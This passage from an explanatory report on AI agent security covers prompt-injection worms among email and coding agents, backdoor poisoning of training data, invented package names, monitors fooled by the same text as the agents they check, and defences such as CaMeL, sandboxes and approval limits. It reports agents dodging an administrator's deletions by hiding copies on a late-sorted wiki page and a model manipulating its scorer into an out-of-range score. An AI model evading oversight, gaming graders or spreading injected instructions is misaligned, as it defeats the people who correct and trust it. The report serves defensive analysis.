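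BeyondMachines directly links the Nx attack to the November wave of Shai-Hulud. But the Nx attack was not a worm, and Shai-Hulud spread through ordinary code.

### Package names that models invent

When models write code, they sometimes include packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, measured how often this happens by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. This rate averaged about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

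An attacker can predict which invented package names to register only if models repeat them. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came up all ten times in 43% of cases and never came up again in 39%. An attacker could find the persistent names by asking the model the same questions as other users.

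Most of the invented package names came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker who registered one would mostly endanger that model's users. A firm that also used a model from another company might notice that the two suggest different packages. But if a model is widely used, a single invented name could affect many programmers.

To test whether anyone would install a package that language models had made up, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty one under a name that models often invented. In early 2024 he reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems probably account for some of them. Alibaba had also copied the name into the installation instructions for one of its projects, so a model's mistake had become documentation that people and other models could read.

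The models in Spracklen's study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably invent fewer packages. Many agents can also check whether a package exists before installing it, but this catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. After that, the agent needs some other reason to be suspicious, such as the package being only a week old.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also try to change the model itself by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of it, which might seem to make the attack harder.

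*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model at every size tested. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training data that were designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Adding only 100 documents did not work reliably.

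The attack needed only 250 documents for both the smallest model and the largest, although the largest had more than 20 times as much training text. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had needed the same share of the text as in the smallest model, it would have needed about 5,400 documents. A likely reason the number did not grow is that the phrase appeared nowhere else, so the extra text did not train the model to respond to it differently.

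An attacker could easily write 250 web pages but might struggle to get them past a developer's filters, a step the experiment skipped by putting them straight into the training data. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a model might need many more examples to learn something more useful to an attacker, such as adding a security flaw to code. The best models are much larger than 13 billion parameters and go through a lot of further training, which could weaken the effect of the poisoning. The result suggests that poisoning is easier than people had assumed, but it doesn't show that anyone could control a current commercial model with 250 documents.

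A poisoned model would be a common cause of failure, because every program that used it would have the same hidden behaviour. Models distilled from it might inherit the behaviour too.

### How close is this to a worm that spreads through models?

A worm of this kind needs a model that acts on the attacker's text and then puts the text where other models will read it. None of the real attacks described here involved a model that did both.

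| Case | Who did it | Did a model act on text it was given? | Did the attack copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud and its successors | Criminals | No | Yes, as code |
| LiteLLM | Criminals | No | As code, within a victim's cluster |
| Nx | Criminals | Yes, at the request of installed malware | No |
| Incorrect llms.txt files | Researchers | Yes | No |
| AGENTS.md test | Researchers | Yes | No |

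The llms.txt study found agents acting on a stranger's text inside companies that hadn't agreed to take part, which the laboratory work had not shown. But nothing spread further from those installations. AgentWorm's skill route involved both installation and further spread, though only on a private network.

The absence of such worms doesn't show that they can't work. Criminals have been able to use scripts that run during installation, which is easier than using an injection that has to persuade a model. They may have more reason to write these worms as registries block those scripts and models become more widely connected.

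A worm that spread through language models would probably also be harder to clean up than ChainDrop. ChainDrop's main file was identical across publishers, so scanners could search for it, and npm could remove infected packages for everyone from one place. If each model reworded the injected instructions, scanners would have no fixed text to search for, though rewording can also weaken the instructions. The copies would also be spread across thousands of companies' mailboxes and customer records, and no one could delete them all from one place.

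## Which large failures are plausible, and how likely are they?

Four large failures seem plausible. A worm could spread quickly among assistants that read messages. An attacker could slowly compromise agents through their memory and settings. Many agents could make the same wrong decision at once. An attack could succeed because the model that should catch it has the same weakness as the model it targets. Some of the conditions for each failure are already in place.

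### A fast worm among message-reading assistants

Suppose a message leads the furniture firm's email assistant to send customer data to a stranger and forward the message to the firm's contacts, whose assistants do the same. The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks the first big AI hack could take this form (*I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, August 2026). He expects the conditions for it in late 2026 or early 2027, when he thinks most targets will probably have AI reading their email and texts.

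The worm would need many assistants that open messages automatically and can send messages without approval, an injection that works on most of them, and an attacker with a list of addresses. Addresses are easy to get, and injections have spread on several models in laboratory tests. Miessler expects attackers to prepare several injections that together work on both the leading companies' models and open ones.

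The number of suitable assistants is much less certain. Millions of people use Meta's Muse, but there seems to be no public count of assistants that read mail as it arrives and reply without approval. Miessler also assumes that attackers will soon have open models as good as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. This assumption may matter less than he thinks, since *Share-Borne AI Virus* found an injection that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna for about $199 in model calls.

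Such a worm would be hard to miss, which is the main limit on the damage. Miessler expects people to notice a mass leak within hours and change their passwords. Providers could then update their models, and mail services could filter the message. Whether noticing within hours is soon enough depends on how long each hop takes, which could be a few minutes or a working day. Either way, nobody could recover the data the worm had already sent.

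Bisconti and colleagues suggest that early signs would be instructions or phrases that recur along a chain of agents, and agents that repeat part of an earlier message unprompted. Ordinary email also quotes earlier messages and repeats signatures, so this test would raise many false alarms. A clearer warning would be a confirmed case of an injection passing from one organisation's agent to another's, even if it went no further.

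Malware that carries its own small model is a different risk because the model would run on the infected device, so the malware would not depend on someone else's assistant following an injected instruction. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap devices such as Android TV boxes.

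### A slow compromise in memory and settings

Miessler also describes an attack on fewer targets, in which the attacker uses stolen passwords without drawing attention. He thinks this could go unnoticed for months.

Injected text can last that long only if agents reread what they saved earlier, outsiders can influence what they save, and owners rarely check it. The first two conditions held for OpenClaw and Hermes in the AgentWorm tests. The third is probably common, since an infected agent can otherwise work normally. The attack doesn't need a high reproduction number, since a malicious skill could reach many agents directly. But there is no public evidence that an attacker has controlled many agents this way for long.

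In the closest real case, which involved no attacker, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. GeekPark's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) (roughly, "The internet's oldest fear, revived by AI"), which draws on a Reuters report, says the agents made more than 15,000 edits to a small German site for programmers. The activity dates from May. In June, the site's administrator began deleting the strange pages in alphabetical order. The agents made backup copies, and one left a note directing others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", which the administrator would reach last. Two outside researchers identified the edits as the work of AI agents in late August. Text that agents leave in shared storage can therefore last for months, even while someone is trying to remove it.

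An injection can do only what the agent's permissions allow, which limits the damage. A model update could also help, because the new model may ignore saved text that the old one obeyed, even though the text is still there. The owner can also wipe the agent's memory, though this also deletes useful notes, or restore an older copy if anyone knows when the trouble began.

The sign to watch for is a change in an agent's settings that its owner didn't make, especially if the same unexplained sentence turns up in agents with different owners. Bisconti and colleagues propose a more general measure, goal drift, which compares an agent's original objectives with its behaviour after many interactions. An agent that learns its owner's preferences will drift too, so someone would still have to judge which changes are legitimate.

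### The same wrong decision, everywhere at once

Suppose thousands of firms' purchasing agents read the same false report that a timber supplier is about to go bankrupt, and each agent cancels its firm's orders. Cancelling is a sensible precaution for any one firm, but the supplier goes bankrupt because they all do it.

This failure requires many agents with similar judgement to receive the same information at about the same time and act on it without approval. The effects of their actions must also accumulate, as they do when everyone depends on one supplier or trades in one market. It can happen without an attacker or any messages between the agents.

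Similar judgement is the condition with the best evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many agents will run on a few similar models because leading models cost so much to train. These models also share much of their training data, and some learn from text that other models wrote. The paper noted that new developers had recently built leading models more cheaply, which could bring more variety. But models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes, and distillation can make their weaknesses more alike.

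Shared information is also common, because agents can all read the same news, prices and package notices. It is much harder to find out how many agents are allowed to cancel orders or make trades without approval. Some already had a good deal of freedom in early 2025, when groups of agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars, according to Hammond and colleagues.

The damage depends mostly on how long the mistake takes to become permanent. If the firms learn by the afternoon that the report was false, they can reinstate their orders. Stock exchanges create such a delay by halting trading after very large price moves, but the timber supplier's customers have no equivalent.

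Bisconti and colleagues call the underlying problem false consensus. They list its signs as answers becoming less varied and more confident without more evidence to support them. A single firm would struggle to notice either sign because it sees only its own agent's decision, which looks reasonable. A provider could see more by comparing how its model handles similar cases for many customers. Outsiders are most likely to notice a small version of the same failure, such as dozens of unrelated firms making the same odd mistake on the same day.

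### An attack that the monitor misses

Many firms use one model, the monitor, to check another, the agent. If both have the same weakness, an attacker can fool them with the same text. For this to work, the text has to reach both models and the firm has to rely on the monitor's verdict. Both conditions hold wherever a model screens incoming messages and nobody reviews the ones it passes. How often the same text works on both models is less certain and will vary from pair to pair.

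Adding more supervising models may not solve the problem. Bisconti and colleagues point out that these models can inherit the biases of the agents they supervise because both are built in the same way. If the supervising models also defer to each other, they can all fail together.

The agent can also attack the monitor. Hammond and colleagues trained a model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when told that a person would score them. The model had learned the trick from the documents, and both models were small and are now old, so the 4% isn't an estimate for current agents. The scorer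 was a larger model from the same family, but the experiment didn't test whether that made it easier to manipulate.

A monitor that fails to detect an attack does no damage by itself, but it lets a worm or a slow compromise last longer. Barriers that don't depend on a model's judgement still work, such as a fixed limit on refunds or a person who approves payments.

This failure has the least obvious early sign, because a monitor that misses an attack doesn't raise an alarm. If alerts fall while the volume of mail stays the same, there may be fewer attacks or the monitor may be missing more of them. The firm can find out which only by other means, such as sending harmless test attacks through the system or checking whether the accounts still balance.

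### Who expects what?

Nobody seems to have derived a probability for any of these four failures. Most published work explains how groups of agents could fail but contains little about how often they will.

Hammond and colleagues think people underestimate the danger because they test agents one at a time. They argue that networks of agents will be faster and more densely connected than older networks, and larger because software is easy to copy. To show how errors can build up, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, then answer questions about the original facts. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also asked for a new style each time, such as a humorous one, so plain copying would probably have lost less information. In February 2025 they described groups of advanced agents as still rare, so their argument was mainly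 about the future. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) covers many of the same risks but focuses on the consequences for whole systems.

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues thought that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, and much less from agents that deceive people. A group of agents can be unsafe even when each one is safe alone, because mistakes and misunderstandings can build up between them. Reid and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide how severe the consequences would be.

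Bisconti and colleagues make the stronger claim that past some point, repairing individual agents no longer restores the group. They think a group can reach that point with or without an attacker. If they're right, the furniture firm could fix each of its assistants and still have a system that didn't work. But they haven't tested the idea or worked out where that point lies.

The only relevant probability comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. One kind was "multi-agent risks", which includes cascading failures and new security weaknesses but also conflict and collusion between agents. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective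 precautions.

This 5% is weak evidence of how likely the four failures are, because it covers a much broader category and the same minimum applies to risks as different as toxic content and AI systems that work better for some groups of people than others. People often overestimate small probabilities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that biases may have inflated the answers. They describe the results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for a 5% estimate could mean anything from 0.5% to 50%.

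The failures can still be compared roughly. A shared wrong decision needs no attacker, and small versions have already happened, as when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. A slow compromise needs an attacker but doesn't have to spread quickly, and it can succeed with only a few kinds of agent. A fast worm needs models that follow its instructions, dense connections and a slow response, all at once, so a large one is probably the least likely of these three. A blind monitor would make either kind of attack more likely to succeed.

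### Reasons for doubt

The best reason for doubt is that nobody had publicly confirmed an outbreak in deployed systems as of late September 2026. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI had seen no sign of one by then either.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because widely connected agents are new. OpenClaw had been in wide use for only about eight months by then. If outbreaks happened once every three years on average (an invented rate), there would be about an 80% chance of seeing none in eight months. The record is also better evidence against a fast worm than against a slow compromise, which might leave nothing to report.

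The quiet is more likely to be because attackers have easier options, such as stealing publishing credentials, than because they are waiting until more people have agents connected to their mail, which is Miessler's other explanation. Rival attackers are unlikely to hold back for long, since the first to act would find the least prepared victims and those who waited would face better defences.

A second reason is that injections and harmful goals often spread less well on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every request for a specific act in the *Mind Viruses* tests, and OpenAI now trains its models against self-replication. Attacks on newer models also cost more to develop, but the $199 injection for GPT-5.6 Luna still reached most of the assistants in the test. CBINEWS raises the possibility that training against these attacks could teach models to carry them out less visibly, but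 it offers no evidence, and so far the training seems more likely to help.

Better models also don't protect agents that run on older ones. A firm may keep an old model because it is cheap or because the firm's software depends on it, and an attacker can look for such firms.

Real software is also far more varied than the software in most experiments. This should slow a worm considerably, because an injection written for one model often fails on another and agents have different tools and permissions. But a worm that works on only one personal agent could still spread very widely if that agent has millions of users who write to each other. Variety also helps less against attacks through a popular component that many systems share, such as the LiteLLM attack, and against correlated errors, which can affect models that look unrelated.

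Finally, a provider can patch a hosted model for all its customers at once. This is probably the strongest practical argument against a long outbreak. Patching works best when the attack is obvious and depends on one provider's model. But someone has to detect the attack first, which could take weeks, as it did with Anthropic's bugs in 2025. Even early detection may not be enough, as in the TanStack attack. Firms that run open models themselves would have to install their own updates.

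Hammond and colleagues are among those most worried about groups of agents, but they accept that such groups could also be made more robust than single agents. If one agent fails, others can take over its work or notice its mistake, depending on how people build the group.

### How bad could it get?

The likelihood of a failure doesn't determine how much harm it would do, so severity must be assessed separately. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic, with these three levels at the top.

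| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The CrowdStrike outage, which cost America's largest companies an estimated $5.4 billion, was severe on this scale. A failure would have to cost more than 18 times as much to count as catastrophic on financial losses alone. This is conceivable, since the total would reach $100 billion if five million firms each lost $20,000 in stolen funds, lost work and clean-up.

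The scale puts a $100 billion loss at the same level as a million deaths, although the two are very different. It also counts damage to democracy or privacy, if the damage is large enough. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. An expert could reasonably give a 5% chance of a $100 billion loss and a far smaller chance of a million deaths.

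A worm or a slow compromise would probably do most of its harm through theft, leaked data and lost working time. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes a similar view of agents like OpenClaw that spread by copying the few text files that define them. It compares their likely harm to that of computer viruses and doesn't consider them a likely threat to humanity's survival. But it warns that the problem could escalate quickly once they begin to evolve.

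An economic loss would become a catastrophe only if the failure reached something people can't do without and lasted longer than they could cope. Losing an email assistant for three days would annoy the furniture firm's customers, but losing the software that schedules a hospital's operations or balances a power grid for that long could kill people. Hammond and colleagues expected agents to move into energy management and transport, and reported that some already recommended actions to military commanders. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts thought a catastrophe possible if fragile AI were built into national infrastructure or defence with no backup.

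An action that nobody can undo is also more dangerous than a long interruption. A bank can sometimes reverse a mistaken payment, but a doctor can't reverse a fatal dose, and a commander can't undo a missile strike. The same mistake by many agents would be worst in settings like these, because the harm could be complete before anyone compared the agents' decisions.

Dependence on agents can make a failure last longer. Another of the experts feared that people would rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't switch them off to find out what was wrong. If the furniture firm switches its agents off, someone has to answer the mail by hand for a week. A hospital that has lost the staff who knew the manual procedure might have to keep using agents it no longer trusts.

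A failure among agents could also do most of its harm by making another danger worse. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". A worm that disabled hospitals' AI assistants would do far more damage during an epidemic or a war than at other times, and an attacker could time its release to coincide with one.

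## Which technical measures limit the spread, and what do they cost?

No single measure would prevent all of these failures, but several can each make an outbreak smaller, and their effects multiply. Halving the chance that a contact succeeds, the number of contacts per day and the time until clean-up would cut the reproduction number from 1.6 to 0.2. Limits on what an agent can do instead reduce the harm that each affected agent causes, often without slowing the spread.

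### Training models to resist

Providers can make a model less likely to adopt injected instructions by attacking it during training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6. The attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defending models. It earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In a later test against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

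OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's results for one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, come from several tests that are easy to confuse.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts | 0.05% succeed |
| A class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered | Under 10% succeed, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections | A sixth as many failures as its best model four months earlier |
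| Several benchmarks of indirect injections in browsing and developer tools | Over 97% accuracy |

The 0.05% success rate is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also measures resistance to the same attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against. The injection that *Share-Borne AI Virus* found for another version, GPT-5.6 Luna, came from a different search.

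"Direct" usually means that the attacker's text goes straight to the model. Indirect injections, which arrive in emails and web pages, are a greater threat to the furniture firm. An accuracy just above 97% would mean a failure rate of almost 3%, about sixty times the headline figure.

OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's other abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, so customers give up little for this protection. The provider, however, has to keep retraining the model because attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker finds a new kind of injection and the company retrains its browser agent to resist it. One such injection made the agent send its user's resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever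 fully solve prompt injection.

### Warnings in the prompt

The furniture firm can't retrain its provider's model, but it can add a warning to its assistants' instructions. In the *Mind Viruses* tests, a one-paragraph warning about patterns of thought that spread themselves stopped nearly all of the spread. It still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for new messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its settings.

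Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. On four of their five models, Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules that OpenClaw users had published. Without any rules, 65% of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%. Adding an explicit ban on changing its settings at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%.

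These rules failed mainly because the injected instruction ended up in the same settings file as the warning. The model gave both equal authority and tended to follow whichever was more specific. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so they don't show that one warning was better written than the other.

Defences also tend to perform better in their designers' tests than against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that rely on markers or reminders in the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

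Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how expensive beating it would be. A defence that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive could still deter many criminals. But their results are a reason to be cautious about the warning in *Mind Viruses*, which has been tested only against a fairly simple search.

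OpenAI reports that filters that scan incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Since some injections will succeed, other defences limit what they can do. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, uses two models so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to find the delivery address in a customer's latest email and send it to the warehouse.

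1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send it to the warehouse. It doesn't see the email.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
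4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who is allowed to read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a fixed rule checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model might return a false address, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the message to every other customer. If the employee had asked for a reply to whatever address the email gave, an attacker could choose the destination without changing the plan. The labels protect against this kind of false data, since a rule could block sending customer records to an address labeled as coming from an untrusted email.

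The supplier's request about dates couldn't change the privileged model's plan either. But the quarantined model might include it in a summary, which the assistant then saves in a customer's file. If the database keeps the text but drops the label, the database assistant can't tell that a stranger wrote it.

CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, which can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a later step. This earlier check avoids running a plan that would fail halfway, but it can also block some safe plans.

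### How many tasks are lost?

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark of ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. Accounts of CaMeL's results on it disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Later tests found that it stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. It completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks in *SecureClaw* (2026), which tested 629 attacks, and almost the same share in *AgentSys* (2026), less than half of what the undefended agent completed.

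Both those papers propose competing systems, and their researchers may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as their own. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes a competing system, helps explain the loss. With its rules switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks, because the rules made many of them impossible. Similar rules reduced a different system's completed tasks in the same way, from 15 of 21 to 8. The strictness of the rules therefore seems to matter more than the use of two models.

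Some newer designs reportedly have smaller losses. *Kairos* (2026) holds risky actions at the boundary between the agent and other systems. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two controls, a gate that checks each action's target and a simpler filter that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
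| CaMeL, tested in *SecureClaw* | 0% | 30% | Not compared here |
| *Kairos* | 1.7% | 52% | 53% |
| Gate in *The Same Zero* | 0.5% | 80% | 87% |
| Tool filter in *The Same Zero* | 0% | 25% | 87% |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so figures can be compared only between the last two columns of the same row. The figures from *The Same Zero* count tasks completed during attacks, and only 4.3% of those attacks succeeded even without a defense. Under attack, *Kairos* completed 37% of tasks, compared with 56% for an undefended agent.

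Fixed checks can also fail because their designers overlooked something. The gate in *The Same Zero* checked for a field called "recipient", but the field in the benchmark's email tool was named "recipients". Tests in simple settings may also overstate how well other defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) used tasks that change as the agent works. Under attack, a model trained to resist injections completed 53% of tasks, down from about 80%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9%.

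Separation is especially difficult for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for the likely possibilities in advance. On a set of tasks chosen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the separated agent completed 28% of them in one attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Attackers could still send it down the wrong branch of its plan by putting misleading items on the screen.

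### Limiting combinations of access

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to adopt than CaMeL because it mostly requires decisions about access. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three at once should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

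The furniture firm's email assistant has all three. The firm could let it read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't handle new customers. The firm could block its access to private mail and customer records, but then it couldn't answer questions about orders. Or the firm could let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after someone approves the draft, which is probably the least disruptive option for a small firm.

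The rule applies to a single agent's session, so a chain of agents can defeat its purpose. The database assistant seems to read only internal notes, but some of those notes repeat what strangers wrote. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering all input by author. At the furniture firm, the email assistant wrote the note containing the supplier's request about dates, so this filter would work only if the note recorded the supplier as the source of the request.

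Meta doesn't report how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it keeps agents from doing. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, that people may approve requests without reading them, and that some useful background agents can't work within the rule.

### Isolation, and how few people use it

Restricting an agent's actions can hide an outbreak without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues tested two controls that OpenClaw already offers. One restricts or disables the commands an agent can run on its computer. The other, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a temporary, separate environment and discards any changes they make to the agent's settings when the session ends.

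| Stage of infection | No control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carried out the harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Agents with restricted commands did no damage in these tests, but they still infected others almost as often as before. They could therefore pass a working attack to a neighbour without the restriction. The sandbox stopped the infection by keeping the instruction out of the settings file. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although a flaw in the sandbox could undermine it.

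A sandbox might not stop an injection that makes an assistant forward a message within the same session, as the Morris II worm did. It may also discard changes the owner wants to keep, such as a new preference saved in the settings. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the sandbox causes to fail.

Few people seem to use either control. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw settings files and were able to read 82. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. None of those three was among the 50 files that came from backups or active installations. Of the 82 files, 51 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't help when an injection arrives in a message the agent is allowed to read.

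People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, so the true share with a sandbox is probably above zero. The result is still plausible because OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning it on by default.

### Narrower links between agents

Agents can also communicate through forms instead of free text. The email assistant could send the database assistant a customer number, a product, a quantity and a delivery date. The form would have no field for the supplier's request about date formats. It would still accept an order for 100 desks instead of 10, and it might have no field for a request to leave the desks with a neighbour. Adding a comments box would allow such requests but reopen the channel for injections.

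*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which one agent reads untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which takes the important actions. In *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), messages between agents can supply information but can't authorise anything. No attack in its AgentDojo test succeeded, and the agents completed 1,640 of 2,240 tasks under attack. The undefended agents in that test performed unusually badly even without an attack, so it's hard to tell how much the defence reduced performance.

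Zhang and colleagues recommend that skills undergo compulsory checks, have limited permissions and carry the publisher's digital signature. A signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is safe. An attacker who steals the publisher's signing key can also sign malware, much as the LiteLLM attackers used genuine publishing credentials.

A limit on sending is less disruptive, since the firm would have to lift it only for the occasional mass mailing. If the email assistant could write to only five new addresses a day instead of ten, the reproduction number would halve. The limit would not reduce spread through a shared file, which an agent writes once and any number of others can read.

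Human approval can stop almost any action, but it takes time. Spending 30 seconds checking each of 80 replies would take the firm's staff 40 minutes a day. One OpenClaw user cited by Zhang and colleagues spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Interruptions also make agents less effective. In *Kairos*, agents kept 90% of their usual performance on tasks that continued after one held action, but only 62% on those with two or more. It therefore makes sense to save approvals for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages to new recipients and software releases.

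Making agents more suspicious of each other can also hinder their work together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Pierre Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues simulated agents working together in a chemical plant after an attacker had taken over one of them. They tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which were false memories of having safely dealt with a malicious message. Both reduced the spread of harmful instructions but tended to make the agents worse at cooperating. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the agents had very few tools, so it is uncertain how much these measures would hinder cooperation in real software. Their own warning might also hinder cooperation, since it could lead an agent to reject another agent's legitimate request to pass something on.

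### Finding and removing what has spread

Before cleaning up, the owner has to find out where the instruction came from and where it spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends logging what an agent retrieved, which tools it requested, what was approved or refused, and what it produced. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) connects such records in a graph that an investigator can follow in both directions. At the furniture firm, someone could trace a changed date format back through the ticket and the customer note to the supplier's email, then trace forward from the email to find other notes it had influenced.

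Logging what each assistant read before it wrote something would help find even reworded copies. But it would also flag many innocent notes, because the email might have been in the assistant's context without affecting what it wrote. The logs would contain customers' private messages, so the firm would have to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

If the assistant saves 40 notes a day and the problem lasted eight days, restoring a copy of its memory from before the problem began would erase 320 notes, most of them probably useful. With good logs, the firm could delete only the suspect notes. It would also have to correct the customer records and code that other assistants had changed, because restoring one assistant's memory does not undo those changes.

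Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that when much of a network is infected, owners may have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because neighbours can reinfect a cleaned agent. The furniture firm should therefore stop all three assistants from reading and sending before it cleans any of them. It should also add a warning or switch to a more resistant model before it restarts them.

The assistants may still have access to other systems in the meantime. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises that suspending an agent should end its current tasks, prevent it from getting new credentials and alert the systems it uses. Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if no one revokes them. After an attack like ChainDrop, though, the firm should remove the malware before revoking credentials.

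### When does a mix of models help?

Whether mixing models helps also depends on how resistant each one is. Suppose the firm's best model adopts a given instruction 5% of the time and two cheaper models each adopt it 30% of the time, all independently. The firm could run its three assistants on three different models or run them all on the best one.

| Harm occurs if | One of each model | Best model for all three |
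|---|---|---|
| All three assistants adopt the instruction | 0.45% | Between 0.01% and 5% |
| At least one assistant adopts it | 53% | Between 5% and 14% |

The ranges depend on whether the three copies of the best model fail independently or always together. Mixing in weaker models adds weak points in either case and makes a complete chain less likely only if the copies usually fail together. A firm that uses a weaker model should keep it away from strangers' messages and sensitive data.

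Adding a second model as a checker can greatly increase token use and still fail to stop an attack. Foerster and colleagues used models from two companies to check what their computer-using agent saw on the screen. This raised the agent's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, and an attack designed to produce a plausible answer still got past the checkers. The furniture firm might do better with a checker that sees only the employee's request and the proposed action, because the attacker's email could not influence it directly. But this checker would miss some mistakes that can be detected only by reading the email.

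### What the furniture firm could change

Most of these measures would fit the firm without a complete redesign.

| Program | Change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | A person approves messages to new recipients, and the assistant can't edit its own settings | Staff time |
| Database assistant | It updates records only from fixed fields and keeps the original source of any free text | Staff handle unusual requests |
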